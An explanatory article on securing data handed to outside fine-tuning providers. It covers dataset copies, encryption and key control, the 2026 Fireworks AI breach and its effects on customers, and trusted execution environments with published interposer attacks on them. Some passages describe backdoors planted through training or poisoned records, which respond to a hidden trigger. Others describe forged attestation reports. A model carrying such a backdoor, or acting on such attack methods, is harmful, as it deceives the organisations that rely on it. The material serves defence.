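# Securing fine-tuning data when the tuning is outsourced: encryption, anonymisation and supervision

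## What is handed over when fine-tuning is outsourced

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing general language model (the base model) on a smaller, specialised dataset. An organisation uses its own records as that dataset so that the resulting model (the tuned model) handles its kind of work. The training needs costly hardware and some expertise, so many organisations pay another company to run it. The customer is the organisation that owns the dataset and orders the work. The provider is the outside company that runs the training, including its staff and subcontractors.

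Outsourcing fine-tuning creates two risks. The provider holds the customer's records and may read them or have them stolen. The customer also gets back a model that it did not see being trained.

Suppose an insurer wants a model that drafts replies to claimants, and has 20,000 past conversations between claimants and its claims staff to tune it on. The conversations contain names, health details and a few passwords that claimants pasted in when they could not log on. Even a few passwords add a separate risk, because they can give access to other systems. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that, at the coding-tool company Cursor, unredacted credentials in stored data gave attackers who had got in through the provider Fireworks AI the means to tamper with a software extension.

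### Records, weights and LoRA

Each training record pairs a user's message with the response the model should give. OpenAI asks for one record per line in a plain text file, which anyone who can open it can read. A line in the insurer's file might contain a claimant's message about six weeks off work after a knee operation, followed by the reply the claims handler sent.

OpenAI requires at least 10 training examples, sees improvement with 50 to 100, and warns that the right number varies greatly with the task. Google Cloud says that hundreds to thousands are typical and that quality matters more than quantity. Before the insurer considers encryption, it should therefore ask whether it needs to send all 20,000 conversations. If 2,000 good ones are enough, it can keep the other 18,000 in-house, which protects them better than any later safeguard would.

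The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model, arranged in large grids called matrices. Text is converted to numbers, which the model multiplies through the matrices to produce probabilities for the next piece of text. During training, software compares those probabilities with the reply in the record and adjusts the weights to make that reply slightly more likely. One pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch. The weights don't store a copy of the file, but enough adjustments can leave a particular record in them in a form that someone can extract. This is called memorisation, and OpenAI notes in its guide that it happens when training runs too long.

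Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheaper and very common alternative. In one layer of the base model, a matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. LoRA adds a second path beside it:

y = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A and B, while W stays frozen. The matrix A reduces x to a small number of values, r, and B expands those to the size of y. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the base model. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, A and B together contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

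Everything the model learns from the customer's records is therefore stored in A and B. The file that holds them, the adapter, often takes up a few hundred megabytes, according to Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025). A thief can copy a file that small in minutes. Merging the adapter into the base model, which replaces W with W + BA, conceals very little, because anyone who has the base model can subtract W to recover BA.

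### Four arrangements

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through a managed service, it uploads its records and gets back a name for the tuned model, while the provider keeps the weights. With OpenAI, this name is a model ID that the customer includes in its requests. Microsoft states that customers cannot download a model tuned for its serverless service, although only they may use it and they may delete it at any time. *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (Google Cloud, 2023) describes a service that shares one frozen base model among many customers and loads each customer's adapter only for the length of a request.

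The provider's machines have to read the records to train on them. If a different company made the model, that company may see none of the data. Microsoft says that training data on its Foundry platform is not available to OpenAI, and AWS says that model makers have no access to the accounts in which its Bedrock service runs their models. The host's own staff can still gain access, though rarely under a rule like Google's. In a 2023 paper, Google said it allowed staff into the area where the training runs if they had a business justification, such as debugging, and promised to log each request.

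A customer without the weights also depends on the provider's plans. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned models last only as long as their base models. OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, the model used in its guide's worked example, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. An insurer whose tuned model is shut down has to tune again somewhere else and hand over the claims conversations a second time.

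**A platform that tunes an open model** starts from public weights and lets the customer download the tuned model. Together AI's *Overview* describes a service that handles the upload, training and hosting, so Together AI holds as much of the customer's data as a closed service would. Customers can download either the adapter or a merged model, as well as intermediate versions. The insurer can then test the model on its own machines for as long as it likes and leave the platform without losing its work, but it also has another sensitive file to protect.

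Some customers hire **a contractor** whose engineers prepare the data and run the training, so those engineers routinely see the records. Dennis Moreau, a security strategist at Intel, presented one such case, in which a third party tuned a model for a global financial consultancy on data that included corporate intellectual property and personal information covered by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The training data had to be pseudonymised (direct identifiers replaced with substitutes) and encrypted in storage and in transit. The job had to run on isolated computers, networks and storage, with all privileged access logged. A contractor returns whatever the contract specifies, usually the weights.

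**A labelling firm** writes or grades the records and may never touch a model. Its workers might rewrite the insurer's clumsier replies or choose the better of two drafts, which requires reading the conversation. The customer gets back a dataset. Labelling firms are easy to leave off a list of who has the data, and they are attractive targets because one firm may hold material from several rival customers. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data and counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers, confirmed a breach in 2026. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the attackers may have accessed some customers' datasets.

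### The life of the dataset

No single provider's documentation lists every copy of the data that a fine-tuning job creates, but reading several providers' documentation together gives a fair picture of where the insurer's conversations would go.

The originals are in the claims system. Staff export them and reformat them as a training file (copy 1). They set part of it aside to test the tuned model later, as OpenAI advises (copy 2), and may send a batch to a labelling firm (copy 3). When they upload the training file, the provider stores it as a file with its own ID (copy 4). With Amazon's Bedrock, however, the input file stays in the customer's own storage bucket and the finished model goes into a bucket that AWS controls, according to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*.

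Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that each have a number. Together AI keeps the result as a separate archive for each job, which its customers can download (copy 5). The archive contains the full text, though it looks like gibberish, and anyone with the model's tokeniser, which is normally public for an open model, can turn it back into sentences.

The training machines then load the records into memory (copy 6). In its 2023 paper, Google promised that input data "remains confined to the user's storage bucket" throughout training. The same paper also described virtual machines loading the training dataset in a separate project that Google's service creates. These statements can both be true only if the promise refers to the stored file, because the machines that do the training need a working copy of the data.

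All later copies are indirect, in the form of weights that the records have shaped. During training the provider saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model (copy 7, and one more for each further snapshot). OpenAI saves one after every epoch and keeps the last three, which have been trained on the data the most times. In Google's paper, temporary checkpoints were deleted automatically within 30 days. Customers seldom think about checkpoints, but the data stolen from Fireworks in October 2026 included unfinished model weights, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The finished model is kept in the provider's storage (copy 8) and, where the provider allows downloads, on the customer's machines (copy 9).

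Logging starts during training and continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Training logs mostly contain measurements, such as how far the model's predictions were from the real replies. They reveal little, though a customer can have OpenAI pass them to another company, Weights and Biases. Usage logs matter much more because they can contain what new claimants write. Google may log prompts to detect abuse, and its Gemini models by default cache customer data for up to 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Microsoft may select a sample of suspicious prompts for automated review and, where necessary, review by authorised employees. The insurer therefore keeps handing over new conversations every working day after it has handed over the original 20,000 for training.

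The provider can still hold the insurer's data after the insurer deletes its upload, because that removes only copy 4. Copy 6 disappears when the machines clear their memory. The token archive, the checkpoints, the finished model and whatever the labelling firm kept must each be deleted separately. The contractor in Moreau's case had to destroy the data, the model and all intermediate artefacts at the end of the engagement, and to scrub the storage both before and after the job, which is about the right scope. Even so, the insurer will want to keep one copy of the tuned model, and if that model has memorised a claimant's diagnosis, the diagnosis will remain in it after every file that contained it has been deleted.

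### Three aims and four adversaries

"Keeping the data safe" covers three different aims, and a safeguard can serve one of them while doing nothing for the others.

Secrecy means that nobody reads the records without the customer's permission. Privacy means that nobody learns facts about a particular claimant in the records, from the dataset or the model. Integrity means that training on the dataset teaches the model what the customer intends, and that the returned model is the result of honest training on that dataset.

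Keeping the data secret does not guarantee privacy. Even if no outsider ever sees the insurer's file, the tuned model may reveal one claimant's surgery in a reply to another. Removing every trace of the claimants from the file protects their privacy, but a competitor who obtains it can still work out how the insurer settles claims. Integrity is a separate concern and would matter even if every record were public.

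The people who might defeat these aims differ mainly in the access they have been given. An outside thief has no right to the data and breaks in wherever the defences are weakest, which may be at a subcontractor the customer has never heard of. A curious provider does the job exactly as agreed but also reads the data it handles. Reading the data doesn't change the model, so no test of the model will reveal it.

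A dishonest provider, or a single dishonest employee, can break the agreement. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that cuts its computing costs by returning the base model unchanged, altering its weights at random, or training on only part of the dataset. The customer may have only a model ID, and has no obvious way to tell because the model still answers questions. More seriously, a dishonest employee could sell the records or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.

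The last adversary is someone who contributed bad records before the customer assembled the dataset, and who may never deal with the provider. The customer passes those records on in good faith. Even with perfect encryption, they would arrive intact, and an honest provider would train on them. The insurer is vulnerable to this because claimants write half of every conversation and have a financial interest in how the model treats claims.

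| Stage | Outside thief | Curious provider | Dishonest provider or employee | Earlier contributor of bad records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and labelling | Secrecy, privacy: steals the export or the labelling firm's batch | Secrecy, privacy: labelling staff read more than the task requires | All three: labelling staff sell records or slant their grades | Integrity: writes the bad records |
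| Upload and storage | Secrecy, privacy; integrity too, if the thief can change files | Secrecy, privacy: opens the stored file | All three: sells, alters or drops records | Integrity: the bad records travel with the good |
| Training | Secrecy, privacy: reads the working copy on a compromised machine | Secrecy, privacy: reads the working copy | Integrity: skips the training, uses part of the data or adds records | Integrity: the model learns from the bad records |
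| Checkpoints and tuned model | Secrecy, privacy: copies the weights and draws records out | Secrecy, privacy: questions the model about its training records | Integrity: swaps or alters the weights | Integrity: the fault sits in the weights |
| Use and logs | Secrecy, privacy: steals logs, or extracts records by questioning the model | Secrecy, privacy: reads new claimants' messages | All three: sells logs, or quietly serves a different model | Integrity: supplies the trigger and gets the hidden behaviour |
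| Deletion | Secrecy, privacy: finds the copies that nobody deleted | Secrecy, privacy: reads whatever the contract forgot to list | Secrecy, privacy: reports a deletion and keeps a copy | Integrity: the fault survives the deletion of the records |

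## Encryption in storage and transit, and who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long random number, can read it. Tuning providers commonly encrypt customers' records while they travel over a network (in transit) and while they are in storage (at rest). Neither kind protects the records during training, when they must be readable.

### From the insurer's computer to the provider's disk

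When the insurer uploads its training file, its computer first agrees on a temporary key with the provider's server, using TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. In the usual method, the insurer's computer picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, a value calculated from it. The server picks its own secret b and sends gᵇ. Each side can now calculate gᵃᵇ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ can't do so in a realistic time on an ordinary computer. The server uses a certificate to prove that it belongs to the provider. Both computers derive the temporary key from gᵃᵇ, use it to encrypt the transfer, and discard it when the connection closes.

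This protection ends at the provider's server, which decrypts the file on arrival. The provider then encrypts it again for storage, usually by a method called envelope encryption, which uses two keys:

1. The storage service asks a separate key service for a new data key, k. The key service returns k along with a copy of k that it has encrypted under a master key, M.
2. The storage service encrypts the file with k, saves the encrypted file next to the encrypted copy of k, and erases the readable k from its memory.
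3. When someone asks for the file, the storage service checks whether that person or program has permission. If so, it sends the encrypted copy of k to the key service, gets k back, and decrypts the file.

The master key never has to leave the key service, which typically runs on tamper-resistant hardware. To replace it, the service can re-encrypt each file's data key, usually only 32 bytes, under a new master key without re-encrypting the file itself. Destroying the master key makes every file protected by it unreadable, including forgotten backups, but copies that someone has already decrypted stay readable.

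Encryption in storage and transit prevents a thief who steals the provider's disks, finds an old backup tape or taps the network cable from reading the data. A breach can still expose an encrypted dataset if the thief has valid credentials, meaning passwords, access keys or anything else that proves to a system that the holder may use it. In step 3, the storage service decrypts the file for anyone who passes the permission check, including a thief with a stolen credential.

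An access key, despite its name, encrypts nothing. It works like a password for software, and most of what follows is about access keys.

### Who holds the master key

Customers who are uneasy about the provider's control of encryption can often take over the master key, to varying degrees.

| Arrangement | Who controls the master key | What the customer can do | Who can still read the records |
|---|---|---|---|
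| Provider-held | The provider | Ask the provider to delete the data | The provider's machines and authorised staff, and anyone who steals their credentials |
| Customer-managed | The customer, through a cloud company's key service | Decide who may use the key, see its use in a log, revoke it | Everyone the customer's rules admit, including the training job, and anyone who steals those credentials |
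| Customer-held | The customer, on hardware outside the provider's cloud | All of the above, and disconnect the key physically | The same people and programs, until the customer refuses a request |

The large services hold the keys unless the customer chooses otherwise. According to AWS's documentation, a customer can have Bedrock encrypt a tuned model with a key the customer manages. The training file can also be encrypted this way, since it stays in the customer's own storage bucket. Microsoft offers customer-managed keys for the training data and tuned models in its Azure OpenAI service, and Google offers them for tuning on its cloud platform. OpenAI lets eligible business customers use a key from their own account at AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure.

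AWS and Google both support customer-held keys through products that leave the master key on hardware outside their clouds and send that hardware a request when they need the key. The insurer should check whether the tuning service accepts such a key, and whether the key also covers the token archive and the checkpoints. If the insurer's hardware fails, the provider can't open the training file, or perhaps the tuned model, until someone repairs the hardware. If the insurer permanently loses the key, it can't recover the data encrypted with it.

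Customer-managed and customer-held keys are useful mainly after something has gone wrong. The insurer can revoke the key without waiting for the provider's help, and the log shows when somebody used it. Until the key is revoked, the insurer's rules have to let the training job decrypt the file, so a thief who has taken over the job's credentials can decrypt it too. Revocation also doesn't protect data on a machine that already has the data key or the records in memory.

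The insurer could instead encrypt the file before upload and never give the provider the key. The provider could then store the file but not train on it, unless the insurer released the key to a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its contents.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

The breach at Fireworks AI in October 2026 shows that encryption gives little protection once a thief has credentials. Fireworks runs and tunes open models for more than 10,000 customers. It described two intrusions across two bulletins, the first published on 9 October and a much fuller one on 9 November.

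On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and customers had stored their own access keys and tokens in them. According to David, Fireworks had no evidence at that point that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or traffic.

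A month later, Fireworks reported that investigators it had brought in from Unit 42, part of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, had found that the intrusion also affected account and billing information. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" were affected for a limited set of accounts. A customer that took the first bulletin to mean its dataset was safe would have lost a month in which it could have been changing passwords.

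The second intrusion came through a cloud firm that hosted Fireworks' research machines and had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder used that firm to reach Fireworks' development machines and "run an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact", according to the bulletin quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The Claims Journal article cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. According to 杨, Fireworks detected the intrusion the day it happened and had seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

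Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group that practises LLMjacking, the theft and resale of access to large language models, with the victim paying for the usage. Greig reports that investigators at Google and its security arm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in such cases. If Fireworks is right about the motive, the thieves wanted computing access and took datasets incidentally. The insurer therefore can't assume that its claims conversations are safe because they wouldn't interest a thief. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials, and nothing the affected companies have published suggests that anyone broke encryption.

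Fireworks says it found no impact on three products, which Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) lists as Inference, Training SDK and Nexus. 杨 adds that all three are set by default to retain no customer data. This is the company's own finding in an unfinished investigation, but it makes sense, since an intruder can't steal stored data if the provider keeps none. Fireworks temporarily switched off self-service upload and download of training datasets, and moved Fireworks Lab training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection.

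### From training data to a malicious extension

Cursor makes a code editor with AI agents that write and change programs. It used Fireworks for both training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Of the customers that have published accounts, only Cursor describes the stolen data as training data. Its *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, traces the attack from one access key to a piece of malware.

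Cursor had issued Fireworks the key to read a storage bucket the companies shared. The bucket held agent traces, step-by-step records of a coding agent's sessions, mostly from 2025. The traces came only from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train models on them. An attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks exposed, and copied data from the bucket.

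The key was read-only, so the attacker could use it to read the traces but not to alter them. Cursor doesn't say whether the bucket was encrypted. Encryption would not have kept the traces secret from the attacker, because the key was meant to give Fireworks readable traces.

A small number of traces contained unredacted credentials. Starting with those, the attacker got into some of the online business tools that Cursor's staff used and found archived source code, customer support data and emails, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

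On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential, this one from Cursor's internal data, to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace, which stores copies of files for faster download. Open VSX, the original source of the extensions, never carried the malware, so checking there would not have revealed it. The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt.

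Cursor reported that the stolen traces came from fewer than 0.05% of users, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials (access keys for software services) exposed. It gives no totals, but 0.05% of a million users would be 500 people. These percentages show how many people lost traces, but they are a poor measure of the harm. The attacker needed only one working credential to move on to the next system, and the people who downloaded the extension may have had no traces in the bucket. Likewise, the few passwords pasted into the insurer's 20,000 conversations could do harm out of proportion to their number.

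### What happened at Uber and Notion

Uber lost personal details and images of driving licences. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reports that 149,346 people were affected and that the stolen data included names, postal addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber confirmed that Fireworks was the provider involved but has not said what Fireworks was doing with the licences. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, reports that Uber referred further questions to Fireworks, which did not answer the specific ones. It is therefore not publicly known whether the licences were used to train or test a model, or whether a model was only reading them.

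The licences were in a cloud storage environment that Uber had created for Fireworks' work, not on the provider's own servers. The intruder entered it with the provider's credentials. According to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*, Uber's own cloud security team managed the environment under Uber's normal procedures. Uber therefore had about as much control over the storage as a customer can have while still letting a provider work on the data. Uber's security systems raised no alert because the intruder's credentials were valid.

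Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October and began containing it. The intruder got into Uber's data on 7 October. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. Fireworks may not have known on the first day that the intruder had credentials for Uber's storage, but an immediate warning to every customer that had issued it credentials might have prevented the theft.

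Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to sort AI chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion (2026) found chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces in the exposed data. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. This makes the writers harder to identify, though people also reveal who they are in what they write. Notion advised affected customers to change any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

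Fireworks contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November about a small set of accessed data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all. Deleting the data protected Notion against further theft, but it couldn't retrieve any transcripts the intruders had already copied.

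Cursor, Uber and Notion each trace their losses to Fireworks. A single intrusion may have caused all three, but David points out that none of the public statements confirm this, and Cursor does not say which of the two intrusions exposed its key. Uber's dates fit the first intrusion. Cursor's key may also have been among the environment variables that the first intruder reached, since they are an obvious place to find such a key, but this is a guess.

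### Controls that would have helped

**Short-lived credentials.** A conventional access key works until somebody cancels it. The insurer can have its storage issue the provider a token that expires after, say, an hour, and renew it only while a job is running. If a thief finds last week's token in a settings file, it will no longer work. Short-lived tokens protect less well against an intruder who controls the provider's systems and can request new ones in the provider's name.

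**Network restrictions.** The insurer's storage can refuse any request that doesn't come from the provider's training machines, even if the credential is valid. This would stop someone who copies a key and uses it elsewhere. After the attack, Cursor expanded such restrictions across its service providers where it could. The second Fireworks intruder ran a workload on the provider's own machines, so the insurer should admit only the addresses its training jobs use, not the provider's whole network.

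**Each job should have its own store.** If the insurer sends 2,000 conversations, they should sit in a bucket that contains nothing else, and the provider's credential should open only that bucket. Uber's case supports this, because the stolen credentials opened no other Uber systems, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026). Cursor's shared bucket was also separate from its business tools, but the traces inside contained credentials that could be used to reach those tools. Credentials should therefore be removed from the data before it is stored.

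**Secret scanning before upload.** A secret scanner is a program that searches text for credentials. It first looks for known formats, since many services begin their keys with a fixed prefix. It may then look for strings that seem random, often by calculating their Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up. A random 20-character key with no repeated characters scores 4.32 bits per character, well above most ordinary words. The measure catches machine-made keys, which are probably most of what turns up in coding traces, but it is much weaker on passwords that people make up. "Bella2019" scores 2.95, the same as the ordinary word "claimants", because each has nine characters with one appearing twice.

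The insurer therefore also needs to search for context, such as "my password is" or a complaint about logging on, and have a member of staff read the matches, which is manageable for 2,000 conversations. It should delete each password it finds from the file and have it reset, because the claims system and perhaps a labelling firm still have the original conversation. Scanning for credentials does not remove personal details, so a file that passes the scan can still contain every claimant's name and diagnosis.

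**Alerts on the provider's accounts.** Uber's experience shows that watching for failed or unauthorised logins isn't enough. But a tuning provider's normal behaviour is unusually predictable. It reads the training file around the start of a job, from a known set of machines, and otherwise has no reason to touch the bucket. The insurer can therefore set alerts for any read when no job is running and any request from an unfamiliar address. It can also put a decoy file beside the real one and set an alert for anyone who opens it. No job needs the decoy, so that person is either an intruder or an employee looking around. These alerts detect a theft only once it has begun, which may be too late because the file takes seconds to copy.

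**Expiry dates.** Most of the traces stolen from Cursor were from the previous year, and Cursor says the storage was used for "historical offline analysis". If Cursor had set traces to be deleted automatically after six months, most of them would have been gone by October 2026. The insurer can set its bucket to delete its contents 30 days after the job ends, and cancel the provider's credential on the same date. It will sometimes have to upload the file again for a second round of tuning, but this is a minor inconvenience.

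The insurer should keep a list of every credential it and the provider have given each other, naming someone who can cancel each one at night or on a weekend. It should then rehearse cancelling them at a quiet time to find out what else stops working. During its own response, Cursor temporarily disabled services well beyond what the evidence required, which also took down some product features. The insurer should cut off access at the provider's first report of trouble. Fireworks' early statement that it had no evidence of access to datasets was a bad reason to wait, even though it was presumably true when written.

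The list should include providers that never see the training file. An insurer that leaves its tuning provider's key with a testing service, for example, has given that service a way into its tuning account. SecurityWeek reported that after a breach at the AI company Braintrust, the company told every customer that had stored keys for other AI providers with it to replace them. At least one customer was affected, and three more reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage.

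If the insurer could adopt only two of these controls, secret scanning and expiry dates would be a sensible choice. They leave less to steal, so they work even when a thief has valid credentials and nobody notices the theft.

### Records that stay sensitive for decades

A 30-year-old claimant's diagnosis may still matter in 50 years, and someone could record the insurer's encrypted upload today and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists. Such a machine could work out a from gᵃ and so recover the key for the whole connection. The stored file is in less danger, because the best known general quantum attack on a 256-bit key still needs around 2¹²⁸ steps, which is out of reach. The weak points are therefore the key agreement during upload and any step that encrypts a data key by similar mathematics. Post-quantum encryption replaces those parts with methods based on problems that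 quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US standards agency NIST published a standard for key agreement, ML-KEM, in August 2024 and urged organisations to begin the switch as soon as possible. In November 2024 its draft transition plan, IR 8547, proposed disallowing the older, quantum-vulnerable methods after 2035. The insurer should act before uploading, because switching later won't protect an upload that someone has already recorded. It should ask whether the provider's upload servers support ML-KEM, preferably combined with the older method so that an attacker has to break both, and make sure that its own software uses it.

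## Training on data the provider cannot read

Encryption in use protects data while a computer calculates with it, which encryption in storage and in transit can't do. Researchers have tried three methods. Special hardware can isolate part of the provider's machine from the provider, cryptography can let the provider calculate with numbers it can't read, and the insurer can run the first few layers of the model itself and send the provider only their output. The third method isn't strictly encryption, and it protects the data least.

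Suppose the insurer has cut its file to 2,000 conversations of about 500 tokens each, about a million tokens in all, and wants to train a LoRA adapter on them for an open model with 8 billion weights.

### Trusted execution environments

On current servers, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is usually a whole virtual machine, a software-simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The hardware prevents even the host's operating system and anyone with the administrator's password from accessing it. With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory using a key that the cloud company's software never holds. Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to its GPUs, which do most of the computation in training, and to the connections between them.

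A LoRA run inside a TEE has five steps:

1. Measurement. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes at all. The hardware folds each new hash into a running value, m ← H(m, H(software)), so the final value, the measurement, depends on every piece and on their order.
2. Attestation. The insurer sends a random number. The processor returns a report that contains this number and the measurement, signed with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
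3. Key release. The insurer's key service compares the measurement with that of the training program the insurer approved. If they match, it sends the data key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
4. Training. The program decrypts the conversations in protected memory and trains the adapter. It encrypts the checkpoints and the finished adapter under the insurer's key before writing them to the provider's disks.
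5. Wiping. The program erases the data key and shuts down. The processor discards the memory key, which makes any leftovers in the main memory unreadable, and the GPU has to clear its own memory before the next customer's job.

With key release, a thief who has stolen a credential also needs a valid report from the approved program.

The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the program copies sample records into a log that the provider can read, the TEE will still run it. The insurer therefore needs the source code, someone competent to read it, and a way to build the program independently and get the same measurement. A provider with a proprietary training program may refuse to share the source code.

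The insurer must also make sure that the key goes to the machine that produced the report, because a report shows what software is running but not where. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a service in which a client and the owner of a LoRA adapter each check a fresh report, the machine's startup records and the public key of the live connection before either releases anything. This is about as careful as current practice gets, but it may not be enough. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert such connections, so that a client verifies a genuine TEE and then encrypts its data to a compromised machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented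 the attack.

### What fits inside, and how much slower it runs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares training speeds on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs with confidential computing switched on and off. With it on, a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, or 13% longer, and one of about 43 billion with a different design took 11% longer. The calculations ran at full speed, but encrypting the data that the GPUs sent one another caused a delay. With numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16, the first model's slowdown rose to 24%, because the calculations got faster while the communication between GPUs didn't. Both researchers work at a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured how much the protection slows training but didn't test whether it keeps the data secure.

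The insurer's job needs only one GPU, so it avoids this traffic. Asad and Grunseid tested single GPUs only on running finished models, and found a slowdown of under 1% with patched software and up to 39% without. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4–8% slowdown for the same kind of work on the older H100. A LoRA run should slow down about as little if the software suits the hardware, but training copies data back and forth in a different pattern, so the insurer should time a short trial first.

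Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, are much more pessimistic. They consider it impractical to train modern large models on a single machine, "let alone within the TEE on that node". They add that CPU TEEs are widely available but support on GPUs and other accelerators is inconsistent. They therefore propose using CPU TEEs only to check samples of the training afterwards.

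Memory requirements show that the two papers are compatible. Full fine-tuning with a common optimiser needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the machine stores gradients and running averages alongside the weights. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 GB, which barely fits in the 1,464 GB of eight B200s, and a model with 400 billion needs 6,400 GB. Spreading the job over several machines is awkward because the protected mode blocks the fast route GPUs normally use to exchange data between machines. With LoRA, the frozen base weights take only 2 bytes each. The insurer's 8-billion-weight model needs 16 GB plus working space, and even a 70-billion-weight model needs 140 GB, which fits in the 183 GB of a single B200.

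A CPU TEE could also hold the insurer's model, but training is far slower on a CPU than on a GPU. Chrapek and Copik found that CPU TEEs can be cheaper or more secure than GPU TEEs for running models, so the insurer might train the model in a GPU TEE and later run it in a CPU TEE to answer claimants.

### How attackers have broken TEEs

Older Intel TEEs could protect 512 MB of memory, while current server versions can protect 1 TB, enough for a large model. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel weakened the encryption to make this increase possible. The same data at the same memory address now always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can tell when a value recurs and gradually work out which value each ciphertext represents.

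Three attacks published in autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and the motherboard. Two were published on 30 September, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* (2025). The first, WireTap, only observes memory traffic. According to Intel, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue used the dictionary method to attack data protected by SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE. The second, Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, actively interferes with memory access. The Hacker News (2025) quotes its inventors as saying that the board "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations" at the flip of a switch, which let them corrupt or replay encrypted memory. It works against both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both attacks were limited to systems with DDR4, the previous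 generation of memory.

TEE.fail, announced on 28 October, extended the listening attack to DDR5, the current generation. Such equipment was earlier estimated to cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They monitored an Intel machine with up-to-date security while it produced a signature, and recovered the key that certifies its attestation reports. With that key they could sign a report for any software on any computer. They also passed off an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads without protection. If a provider used this attack, an insurer would receive a valid report and release its key, exposing its conversations on an ordinary machine.

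Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, for the same reason. Intel has also indicated that an update can't change how current processors encrypt memory. On Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reported that Intel pointed to a memory-encryption feature on some of its processors as additional protection and urged customers to secure their machines physically. This advice is reasonable for a company that owns its servers, but it helps much less when the company that might fit the circuit board is the one the TEE is supposed to keep out.

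Newer attacks are more practical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact DDR5 interposer that takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed. The interposer drops selected writes to memory. The old data remains and still decrypts correctly, so the processor keeps using it. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation reports.

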